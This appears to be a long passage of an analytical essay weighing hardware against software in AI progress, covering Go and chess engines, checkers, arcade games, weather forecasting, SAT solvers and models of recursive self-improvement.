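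Huang and Müller chose these positions because they expected MCTS to fail on them, so the results do not show how often such failures decided games. The results are also compatible with ratings that keep rising as computing power grows. Schäfers's version of MCTS ran on up to 2,048 processor cores. In *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search for HPC Systems* (2014), Schäfers calls extra playouts "an almost safe source" of strength but lists capturing races as an exception. A program can improve in most positions and still lose games to opponents who steer it into positions it misjudges, as Kasparov did with Deep Blue in 1996.

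More knowledge did not always help either. Gelly and Silver found that a playout rule that plays better by itself can make the whole search weaker. The two sides' errors in the playouts need to roughly cancel, and programmers mostly achieved this balance by trial and error. By 2014, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, progress had slowed after rapid early gains.

### Would the method have worked in 1993?

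Thirteen years passed between Brügmann's paper and Crazy Stone. Perhaps nobody thought of adding a tree, or computers were too slow to make it worth trying. In a piece about Fuego, Communications of the ACM favored the hardware explanation. It noted that programmers had long known both Monte Carlo methods and tree search, and credited the breakthrough to modern parallel processors and the algorithms that exploit them.

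MoGo's results allow a rough check. Grace gives a ten-thousand-fold increase in computing power over two decades, or one doubling every 18 months. At that rate, a typical machine of 1993 was about 630 times slower than one of 2007, though the real ratio for a single PC could easily be two or three times larger or smaller. In a ten-minute game on the 9×9 board, MoGo could have run about 480 playouts per move on the 1993 machine in the opening and 30 in the endgame, or perhaps 250 on average.

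With two hours per game instead of ten minutes, a 1993 computer could have averaged about 3,000 playouts per move, the number in Gelly and Silver's tests. It could therefore have won about 24% of its small-board games against the GNU Go of the mid-2000s using plain UCT, and 69% using RAVE and the learned estimates. That would probably have been impressive in 1993. By about 1998, a PC could have managed the same number of playouts in a ten-minute game. On the small board, then, programs lacked the algorithm for most of the following decade, and parallel processors were not essential.

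The full board was much harder because it has about 4.5 times as many points as a 9×9 board. Each playout takes about 4.5 times as long, and the player has to divide the available time among about 4.5 times as many moves. Even with two hours for the game, a 1993 machine could have run only about 290 playouts for its first move. UCT normally tries every move once before it starts comparing them, and the first player has 361 to choose from, so the program would have run out of time before trying them all.

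On the full board, each early doubling also added 300 points or more in self-play, so slow hardware limited the method far more than on the small board. A large parallel computer could have made up much of the difference. Zugzwang's chess experiments, published in 1994, covered a 500-fold range of speeds by adding processors, and playouts are easier to divide among processors than alpha-beta search. But Zugzwang's individual processors may have been slower than a good PC, and someone would have needed a reason to use that much computing power on a method whose only published program played at 25 kyu.

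Developing the method also took more computing than using it to play. Gelly and Silver played 2,300 games against GNU Go to test each RAVE setting. Computing MoGo's moves for that many games took about seven hours at its 2007 speed, but would have taken about six months on a 1993 machine. A programmer in 1993 could have written UCT in an afternoon, but tuning it into a strong program would have taken years.

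## Neural networks in Go and chess: computing for training and computing for search

In 2013 the best Go programs still needed about four handicap stones against top professionals. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1 without a handicap, closed this gap by combining MCTS with neural networks, which learned first from human games and then from self-play. Such a program needs computing power both to train the network and to search during the game. Whether earlier programmers lacked the idea or the machines depends mainly on how much computing the training would have required.

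### How the networks guide the search

AlphaGo used a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value network, which estimates who will win. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero combine the two in one network, as does KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's rule for choosing which move to explore next. The search takes the move with the highest value of

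V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where V is the average value the network has given to the positions searched after that move, P is the move's policy probability, n is the number of playouts that began with the move, and N is the total for all moves. A playout here is one pass down the tree, and it ends when the network evaluates a new position.

The policy narrows the search because the probability it gives a move, P, multiplies that move's exploration bonus. After 100 playouts, an untried move with a probability of 20% has a bonus of 2.2, while one with a probability of 0.1% has a bonus of 0.011. The second move's bonus would be only about 0.35 even after 100,000 playouts, by which time plain UCT would normally have tried every move.

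The network's value estimate replaces the random games that older programs played to the end. The first AlphaGo still averaged the estimate with the results of random games, but AlphaGo Zero used only the estimate. A network can learn that a group of stones is safe, even if random play often loses it.

KataGo trains its neural network on games it plays against itself. The network's policy output learns to predict how the search divided its playouts among the moves, and its value output learns to predict who won. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better games for training. Each round therefore stores some of the results of past searches in the network.

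### More search with the same network

DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo in *Nature* gives the program's rating on different hardware at two seconds a move. On a single machine, AlphaGo reached 2181 with one graphics processor (GPU), 2738 with two and 2890 with eight. Spread over many machines with 280 GPUs, it reached 3168. Going from 8 to 280 GPUs, a 35-fold increase, added 278 points, or about 54 per doubling. The second GPU alone added 557 points, probably because a single one could not keep up with the rest of the machine.

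Better training later achieved nearly the same strength with almost none of this hardware. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3055 without search. The version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui in 2015 used 176 GPUs and was rated 3144. Search still added a great deal to the better network, raising AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5185.

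In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt AlphaZero at Facebook and measured how much search adds to playing strength when the network is fixed. One copy of the program ran twice as many playouts as the other, at levels from 800 to 25,600 per move. The copy with more playouts won 80 to 90% of its games as White but only 55 to 75% as Black, and its score as Black fell toward 50% as the playouts increased. They put the overall gain at about 200 Elo points per doubling of playouts.

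The difference between the colours makes the gain from search look smaller than it is, much as draws do in chess. If White's 7.5 points for moving second are too many, Black has less chance of winning as both sides improve, however well it searches. Averaging the Elo leads for the two colours removes this effect. If the side with twice the search still scored 85% as White, but its score as Black fell from 75% to 50%, the gain fell from about 245 Elo per doubling to 150, while White's advantage grew from 55 Elo to 150.

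Wang and colleagues found that KataGo gained 325 points over playing without search when it used 8 playouts, and 1,762 points when it used 512. They describe the ratings as roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of playouts, with similar slopes for weak and strong networks. But these two results don't fit a straight line, since the gain averages about 108 points per doubling up to 8 playouts and about 240 per doubling from 8 to 512. The ratings also come from self-play, which may exaggerate the gains.

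One estimate is that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 playouts, better than any human. This could be off by a few hundred rating points because it relies on linking the ratings of several programs to ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins against four leading professionals.

KataGo gains much less from search against an opponent built to exploit it. Wang and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo by capturing a large ring of its stones, although the program loses to amateurs. It won 95.7% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 playouts, and 72% against a nearly identical version that used 10 million. By the Elo formula, KataGo gained only about 33 points per doubling of playouts. More search did not reliably fix this weakness, just as it did not fix the older programs' trouble with capturing races.

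In chess, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* gives ratings for a small network with 6.3 million parameters, based on matches against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1658 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 41 |

Each rating comes from 100 games and has a margin of error of about 50 points. The two longest searches also examined several positions at once, which saves time but can weaken the search. In *Efficient Thinking*, a paper posted on a chess forum, Alsakka (2026) reports a similar gain of about 58 points per doubling between 800 and 12,800 playouts. The gain per doubling shows no clear decline over that range, but the margins of error are too wide to rule one out.

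### How far training can replace search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between computing for training and computing for search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Networks learn Hex quickly on small boards, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gives the ratings a fixed upper limit. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method and saved 2,800 versions during training. Each version played 1,024 games against every other version for its board size.

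The best rating for a given amount of training compute rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase, or 150 per doubling, until play was almost perfect. Jones then varied the number of positions searched by networks trained on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512. Ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search compute. If a network needs to search 512 positions to reach some level, a network with ten times the training needs about 34, and one with a hundred times the training needs two or three. More training can no longer reduce the search once it is down to a single position.

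This surprised Jones, who had thought that improving play took much less computing through search than through training. Search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's choices in all positions. But a program has to search again at every move, after being trained only once.

Suppose that training takes as much computing as searching for a million moves. Ten times as much training then adds computing equal to nine million moves' worth of search, but saves 14/15 of the search on each move. The savings therefore exceed the extra training after about 9.6 million moves. A single match is far too short to reach that number, but a program that thousands of people download can easily reach it.

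In chess, a small network cannot always make up for its size by searching more. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* also describes a network with about 470,000 parameters, one-thirteenth as many as the main network, that was trained on the main network's training games. The small network reached a rating of 2873 with 100,000 positions per move, while the main network was slightly above that with 1,000. If the work per evaluation is proportional to the number of parameters, the small network did about seven times as much work for roughly the same result.

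Neumann and Gros found a much smaller return on training in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. In both games, strength grew as training compute to the power of 0.55, or about 66 Elo points per doubling of compute. Jones's results for Hex correspond to a power of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros do not know why Hex is so different. The reason may be the games themselves, or that Jones made the larger networks deeper as well as wider.

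They also varied the size of the networks and trained each one long enough that training time did not limit its strength. Strength grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, or about 105 points per doubling. Together, the two results predict that with ten times the training compute, the best network should be about four times as large. By this rule, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were too small for the amount of computing DeepMind used to train them, though the rule comes from much simpler games.

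Larger networks do not always play better. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) links the exceptions to games in which endgame positions are among the most common in the training data. In these games, larger networks got better at endgame positions but worse at the more important early ones.

### Chess networks that play without search

A network that plays well without search is the extreme case of moving computation from the game into training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to predict Stockfish 16's evaluation of every legal move in a position. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move and plays the best, without considering any replies. The largest, with 270 million parameters, was rated 2299 in a tournament of programs. The same tournament shows what other programs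 gain from search:

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | 400 playouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Without search, Leela's policy network was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's and only 178 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 playouts. Search still added 566 points to Leela.

The network trained by Ruoss and colleagues also depends on search, but Stockfish did the searching in advance. It produced 15.3 billion evaluations at 50 milliseconds each, which would take a single copy of the program about 24 years. With the same 50 milliseconds per legal move, Stockfish was rated 2711 in the tournament, 412 points above the network. Making the network 30 times larger, from 9 million to 270 million parameters, added 274 points to its rating.

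Ruoss and colleagues call their network's play grandmaster level because it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the term. They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games. Apart from online play, they know of only one recorded result against a person, a five-game match with a player rated about 2100. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network won that match 5–0 without search.

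Nearly all of these networks learn by imitating a program that searches. Miłosz and colleagues took the strongest of them, a Leela network that uses Monroe and colleagues' transformer design, and trained it further by having it play itself without search. Its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength hardly changed. A version trained only on puzzles improved more on that set but lost about 260 rating points in play. Puzzle scores are a poor substitute for ratings when comparing these networks.

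Even a small search can correct many of a weak policy's mistakes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a Leela network that researchers weakened by taking its move choices from the second-to-last layer instead of the last. On puzzles that the intact network solved, the weakened one found the solution 76.7% of the time without search, 98.6% when it searched 8 positions, and 99.6% when it searched 32.

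The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search.

### Could earlier computers have trained these networks?

In a comment on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a reader claimed that KataGo ranks 5 dan on a Go server when it runs on a single processor core with one playout per move, and that older programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters. The reader gave no data, but published results are consistent with the claim. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays at the level of a weak professional, who would normally need a smaller handicap against top players than the best programs of 2013 did.

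Someone who holds the software view would consider the question settled, because the better program wins on far less hardware. The reader drew the opposite conclusion, because tree search was old and the improvement came from new hardware that made neural networks practical. The first argument is about the hardware used to play, and the second is about the hardware used for training.

A late-1990s PC could have used a small early KataGo network at tournament speed if someone had supplied it, so the playing machine was not the main obstacle. According to Wang and colleagues, one pass through that network takes about 2 billion arithmetic operations, compared with about 33 billion for a large KataGo network. At 100 million operations a second, the PC would have needed about 20 seconds for the small network and five and a half minutes for the large one.

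Training is much more expensive. A GPU-year is the work of one GPU running for a year, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks:

| Program | Training cost |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go | about 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | about 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, 2019 | about 1.4 GPU-years |
| KataGo, as tested by Wang and colleagues | at least 43 GPU-years |
| Small chess network, 2026 | 0.05 GPU-years, on newer GPUs |

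The GPU in the KataGo figures dates from 2017. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, the 2019 version of KataGo would have taken about 140 GPU-years to train in 2007 and more than 14,000 in 1997. The small chess network, which trained for 2.5 days on eight GPUs of a type released in 2024, gives almost the same numbers. Both calculations understate the training time, because they assume that earlier computers suited neural networks as well as modern GPUs do. Plaat recalls that researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games, and that many master's theses had confirmed this before GPUs changed the situation in 2013.

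The hardware view is clearly right for 1997, at least about networks that learn from self-play, because nobody could have paid for the 14,000 processor-years needed even with today's methods. The case is weaker for 2007, when 1,000 suitable processors could have done the work in about seven weeks, a very large but possible project for a game program.

But a team in 2007 would also have needed Wu's methods. With AlphaZero's original method, the training would have taken thousands of processor-years. Wu's version of KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computing, a reduction equal to more than eight years of hardware progress at the same rate. Among other changes, Wu had the program search most moves only briefly, so that it finished more games, and learn move choices only from the longer searches. He also had the network predict which player would own each point at the end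 of the game, so that it could learn where on the board it had lost.

These are software gains, and some of them use knowledge specific to Go. Wu found them after DeepMind had used thousands of chips to show that the basic method worked, and testing them took further training runs. The chess network also took experiments to develop, and the $43.20 spent on rented computing for its final training run doesn't cover any of them.

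A network can also learn from human games, as the first AlphaGo initially did, and these take no computing to generate. In 2007, a network that only imitated good players would have taken much less computing to train than one that learned by self-play from scratch, and MCTS could then have improved on its choices. Tian and colleagues' examples of Go networks trained on human games all date from 2015, although programmers had had large collections of such games for years. That delay is the best argument that programmers were missing an idea, but it is hard to say how strong a program combining such a network with MCTS would have been on the computers of 2007.

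## How far the result carries over to other problems

Chess has four features that let a program play better on faster hardware. The rules are exact, so the program can work out where any series of moves leads. Counting the pieces takes almost no time and gives a usable score in most positions. Every game ends in a clear result, so programmers can see whether a change helped. And each side makes about 40 moves in a game, with a separate search for each, so searching a few plies deeper can improve every move.

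Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's speed at two positions a second and Deep Blue's at 200 million. A machine that fast can win with much cruder judgment than a person's if it has some way to judge a position with little computation. Go had no such method, and chess-style search failed there.

### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has all four features, but extra search seems to have stopped being worthwhile sooner there than in chess. In August 1992 Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, lost a world championship match to Marion Tinsley, who won four games to two with 33 draws. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) argued that more search eventually stops being worth the extra computation, and that checkers programs were close to that point. They described their evidence as anecdotal.

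By 1996 the checkers program Chinook had lost one of its last 242 games against the strongest players. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) reports that in its rare losses, the opponent left the program's opening library early and reached a position that the program could judge correctly only by searching more than about 25 plies. In some positions even 50 plies were not enough. Between 1992 and 1994, a roughly tenfold increase in computing power deepened Chinook's search by at least two plies. At two plies per tenfold increase, going from 25 plies to 50 would take more than a trillion times as much computing power.

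The early self-play evidence was weak. Junghanns and colleagues reported that the copy that searched deeper kept scoring about 80% in chess, while its advantage shrank in checkers and Othello. Heinz rejected this supposed "chess anomaly" because the conclusions that the published matches supported with confidence were the same in all three games.

Martin Fierz, who wrote a checkers program, agreed that Chinook's matches were too short. Each had 40 games, which he recalled left an error of five or six percentage points. Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, says he repeated the experiment with much longer matches and found a statistically significant decline. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

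Fierz thought the cause was specific to checkers. Players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly, and a deep search soon reaches positions whose results the program has stored. A program can therefore make a mistake only in the first 10 to 20 moves. In his rough example, searching ten plies deeper cuts the number of positions where a program can make a mistake from 20 to 10 in checkers, but only from 100 to 90 in chess. He concluded that chess would not show the same decline.

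Heinz also found diminishing returns in chess, using Fritz, which played without any stored endgames. Most of the decline in Fritz's returns came from draws, which are also common in top-level checkers. A more general explanation is that more speed improves play only while a program still makes mistakes that a somewhat deeper search would catch. Junghanns and Schaeffer point out that exhaustive search would make knowledge unnecessary, just as perfect knowledge would make search unnecessary. Checkers programs of the 1990s were much closer to that limit than chess programs were.

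In Othello, the player who makes the last move has a large advantage, which players call parity, but for most of the game search cannot reach that far ahead. According to Brockington's *Keyano Unplugged*, a deep search near the start cannot determine who will have this advantage, so the evaluation function has to estimate it. Near the end, the best programs all calculate the rest of the game exactly, and most can start doing so within a move or two of each other. Reaching a winning position by then matters much more than solving it quickly.

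Othello programmers also had to find their own ways to use speed to search deeper. Null-move pruning, which helps chess programs, does not work directly in Othello because passing is often an advantage. Brockington's program instead used ProbCut, which estimates the result of a deep search from a shallower one and skips the deep search when the answer looks clear.

### Sixty-two video games

More speed does not always help, even when a program can simulate a problem exactly and the result is clear. Nelson, in *Investigating Vanilla MCTS Scaling on the GVG-AI Game Corpus*, tested a plain version of MCTS on 62 single-player arcade and puzzle games from a competition for general game-playing programs. The program could simulate each game but had no knowledge of how to play it. Each playout ran at most ten moves ahead, and if the game had not ended by then, the program used its points at that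 stage as the evaluation.

The competition allows 40 milliseconds a move, enough for about 30 playouts. Nelson varied the number of playouts from 1 to 1,024 and played each game 25 or 50 times at each setting. The program won about 22% of its games at the competition's limit and 26% with 256 playouts, but two more doublings brought no further improvement.

The extra search mainly changed how the program lost. At the highest settings, it died or otherwise lost outright in only 22% of games. In about half of all games, it survived but lost when time ran out. Staying alive often requires looking only a few moves ahead, such as to step away from an enemy. Winning may take a long series of steps toward a goal, and the score does not always reflect progress. Unlike chess, these games lack a useful way to evaluate positions, and they don't divide as neatly into short searches.

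In more than half of the games the program rarely won at any setting, and in a few it usually won even with very little search. The faster versions did clearly better than the slower ones in only about a dozen games. This is partly because playouts stopped after ten moves, so extra speed mostly let the program compare more lines rather than longer ones. A program that used the speed to look further ahead might have gained more.

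### Weather forecasting, protein folding and oil

A weather model also simulates the future, using the laws of physics instead of the rules of a game. It divides the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly calculates how wind, pressure and heat change in each. Halving the size of the boxes in every dimension takes eight times as much computing. The European forecasting centre reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. By this rule alone, that takes about 13,000 times as much computing.

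Simulating the weather is less exact than simulating a chess game. The model only approximates the physics, and it starts from imperfect measurements, whose errors can grow quickly. Forecasters often run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results diverge, which can multiply the computing required by 50 to 100.

Thompson and colleagues compared the computing power of NOAA, the US weather agency, with the errors in its temperature forecasts. The average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop of about a third of a degree. Computing power explained 94% of the variation in error three days ahead and 73% seven days ahead.

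NOAA's computing power grew by a factor of about 10^0.18 a year, or eight orders of magnitude over those 45 years. At a third of a degree per order of magnitude, the error should have fallen by 2.7 degrees, close to the 2.8 observed. But, as in chess, the regression can't separate the effect of computing from that of anything else that improved steadily. Forecasters also gained better models and many more observations, including those from about 230 satellites.

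Progress over decades is easier to measure in weather forecasting than in chess, because a degree of error meant the same in 1972 as in 2017, whereas chess ratings come from separate pools of players. Forecasters can also test directly whether a computer twice as fast would help, by letting a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two. This is equivalent to a self-play match.

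Thompson and colleagues do not report how much each doubling improved results in such tests. They also have no results for old weather models run on new computers with the same observations. The evidence that more computing helps is about as clear for weather forecasting as for chess, but there is much less evidence on how much of the gain comes from hardware and how much from software.

Researchers do not usually class this kind of weather model as AI, because it solves the equations of physics and makes no choices of its own. Chess counted as AI because people thought playing it well took human expertise. Forecasting once took human expertise too, in the form of weather lore and personal observation. Defining AI as any machine that takes over skilled mental work would include weather models, but also much ordinary scientific computing.

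There is much less evidence for protein folding, the task of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from a regular prediction contest and could extract computing figures for only five programs. Each tenfold increase in computing was associated with 6.7 more points on a 100-point accuracy scale, but with so few programs, the 95% range runs from about 2 to 11 points. Two of the five programs are versions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's neural-network system, which used new methods as well as more computing.

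The oil result rests on data from one company, BP, which uses computers to map rock layers from seismic waves before it drills. Thompson and colleagues meant to study four companies, but two had too few data and the figures for a third looked unreliable. They estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power raised BP's drilling success rate by 43 percentage points, while running out of easy sites lowered it by 14 points a year.

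These estimates cannot hold over the whole period, because a success rate can only move between 0 and 100%. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which would have added 228 percentage points, while the harder sites would have subtracted 294. The regression estimates two very large opposing trends from 33 observations, so a small error in one produces a large error in the other. Its 85% figure is a share of the variation that remains after removing the time trend, not of all the variation in drilling success.

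### Problems where software did as much

The other problems Grace examined show no single pattern. In a set of physics simulations, hardware accounted for about half of the improvement. The largest number anyone had split into its prime factors grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but Grace could not tell how much of this came from a ten-thousand-fold increase in computing power. In mixed integer programming, a method for planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, some software roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, which is faster than hardware improved.

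Computer scientists have made one of the cleanest comparisons on the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A solver receives a long logical formula and has to find true-or-false values that make it true, or prove that none exist. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three old solvers and three new ones on a Pentium III from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and the same amount of memory for each of 200 formulas. These are the average numbers solved:

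| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

Fichte and colleagues compared the new solvers on the old computer with the old solvers on the new one. The new solvers solved 94 formulas and the old ones 80, so the researchers concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. But each group solved 124 formulas if we count every formula that at least one of its three solvers solved.

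The four figures give the comparison that Christiano wanted for chess. New software alone added 41 solved formulas and new hardware alone added 27, but the two together added 138. The remaining 70, about half of the total gain, appeared only when the new solvers ran on the new computer. The faster computer multiplied the odds of solving a formula by about 2 for the old solvers and about 24 for the new ones, so the limit of 200 formulas does not explain this effect.

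Individual solvers differ even more. On the old computer, a Pentium, Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 formulas and MapleSat, which won a major contest in 2019, solved 77. On the new computer, Grasp solved 76 and MapleSat 195. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat's data structures and its tuning for modern hardware limited its performance on the Pentium. But Glucose, another new solver, solved 106 there, so not all new software depended on fast hardware to the same degree.

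The choice of formulas may exaggerate the combined gain. The formulas came from contests held in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used them to tune the newer solvers, probably on machines more like the one from 2019. Even so, the result is good evidence that the joint view applies beyond games.

### The selection objection

Chess may be a misleading example because researchers study it for its smooth, measurable progress. To relate skill to computing power over decades, they need a task on which programs were neither hopeless nor perfect for most of that time. That excludes problems on which programs made no progress until recently and those that a single breakthrough solved. On the remaining tasks, each increase in speed tends to bring a visible gain, so they may make computing power look more important than it usually is.

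How researchers choose test problems can also change the apparent rate of progress. Grace found improvements of 5 to 15% a year in SAT contests, while surveys using problems chosen afterwards showed much faster progress. Developers also tend to improve whatever a contest measures, so Grace expects measured progress to overstate the progress that people care about.

Chess is less open to this objection than most of the other examples. Grace recommends relying on problems that people singled out early, and Shannon proposed chess in 1950, before anyone knew how chess programs would progress. The physics simulations and the integer programming software attracted attention because they had already improved a lot.

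Thompson and colleagues reply that the same techniques are used in many fields. Scientists and engineers use more computing to make finer approximations, search deeper and repeat an analysis under different starting conditions. Thompson and colleagues also cite a research firm's collection of 690 projects in which powerful computers brought economic or scientific benefits. These examples cannot refute the objection, however, because the collection leaves out projects where more computing did not help.

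The video games in Nelson's study are a fairer sample in one respect, because the competition's organisers did not choose them for their response to faster search. Only about a fifth of the 62 games responded clearly, although all of them could be simulated and had a definite result. This result comes from one simple program, but it suggests that exact rules alone are a poor guide to whether speed will help.

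Grace notes that fast-improving problems can still show the upper end of the range of improvement rates, as long as nobody mistakes them for typical ones.

### What AI forecasters take from the chess record

Grace collected these histories to help predict an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve the software they run on. Grace suggests that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, such an explosion might take about that long. The size of each improvement also matters, because a large one could put a single developer far ahead. Chess ratings rose smoothly from year to year from the 1960s until about 2008, which is mild evidence for gradual change. Grace warns that AI systems doing research could be more numerous and productive than human researchers, so past rates are not a strong guide.

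Hippke drew nearly the opposite lesson from chess. The best program's rating rose gradually, but a modern program on a 1994 PC would have been a sudden leap in playing strength. Both can be true, because the gradual rise shows that programmers found improvements at a steady pace, not that each improvement had to wait for faster machines. Christiano was concerned that some improvements did have to wait.

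Economists have since built this concern into formal models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or computing power. They measure algorithms by how little training compute a given level of ability requires. Progress in algorithms then accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1

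where a is the percentage change in the rate of improvement when algorithms become 1% better, apart from any help from AI; b is the change in that rate when AI becomes 1% more capable; and c is the change in AI's capability when algorithms become 1% better.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate from rough data that each one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has actually added about 9% since the first coding agents appeared, and that this figure has been rising. They are cautious partly because progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing computing power. If new algorithms help mainly on larger machines, c will be smaller when the machines stop growing.

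### Whether software gains in language models depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this dependence in language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed several of the improvements from a small model to measure how much compute each one saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

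They then compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the type of network it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, as MapleSat's did on the faster computer. Most of the other changes they tested gave about the same saving at every scale.

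Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data. The value of both changes depends on scale. The extrapolation is very long, since their largest network had 29 million parameters. They also had to assume that developers followed the old rule before they adopted the new one.

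If this result is right, software can appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. Suppose that a new algorithm's advantage over an old one grows as compute to the power of 0.2 (an invented figure). Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the measured advantage would grow 33% a year (4.1^0.2 ≈ 1.33) from scale alone, although using the new algorithm as the baseline would show no progress.

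Software progress can still greatly reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, halving about every nine months. This does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues' finding of small gains at small scales, because GPT-2 was much larger than any network they trained.

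*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had too little data to test whether software gains depend on scale, so its estimate assumes they are the same at every scale. It notes that gains may be faster at 10^25 training operations than at 10^21.
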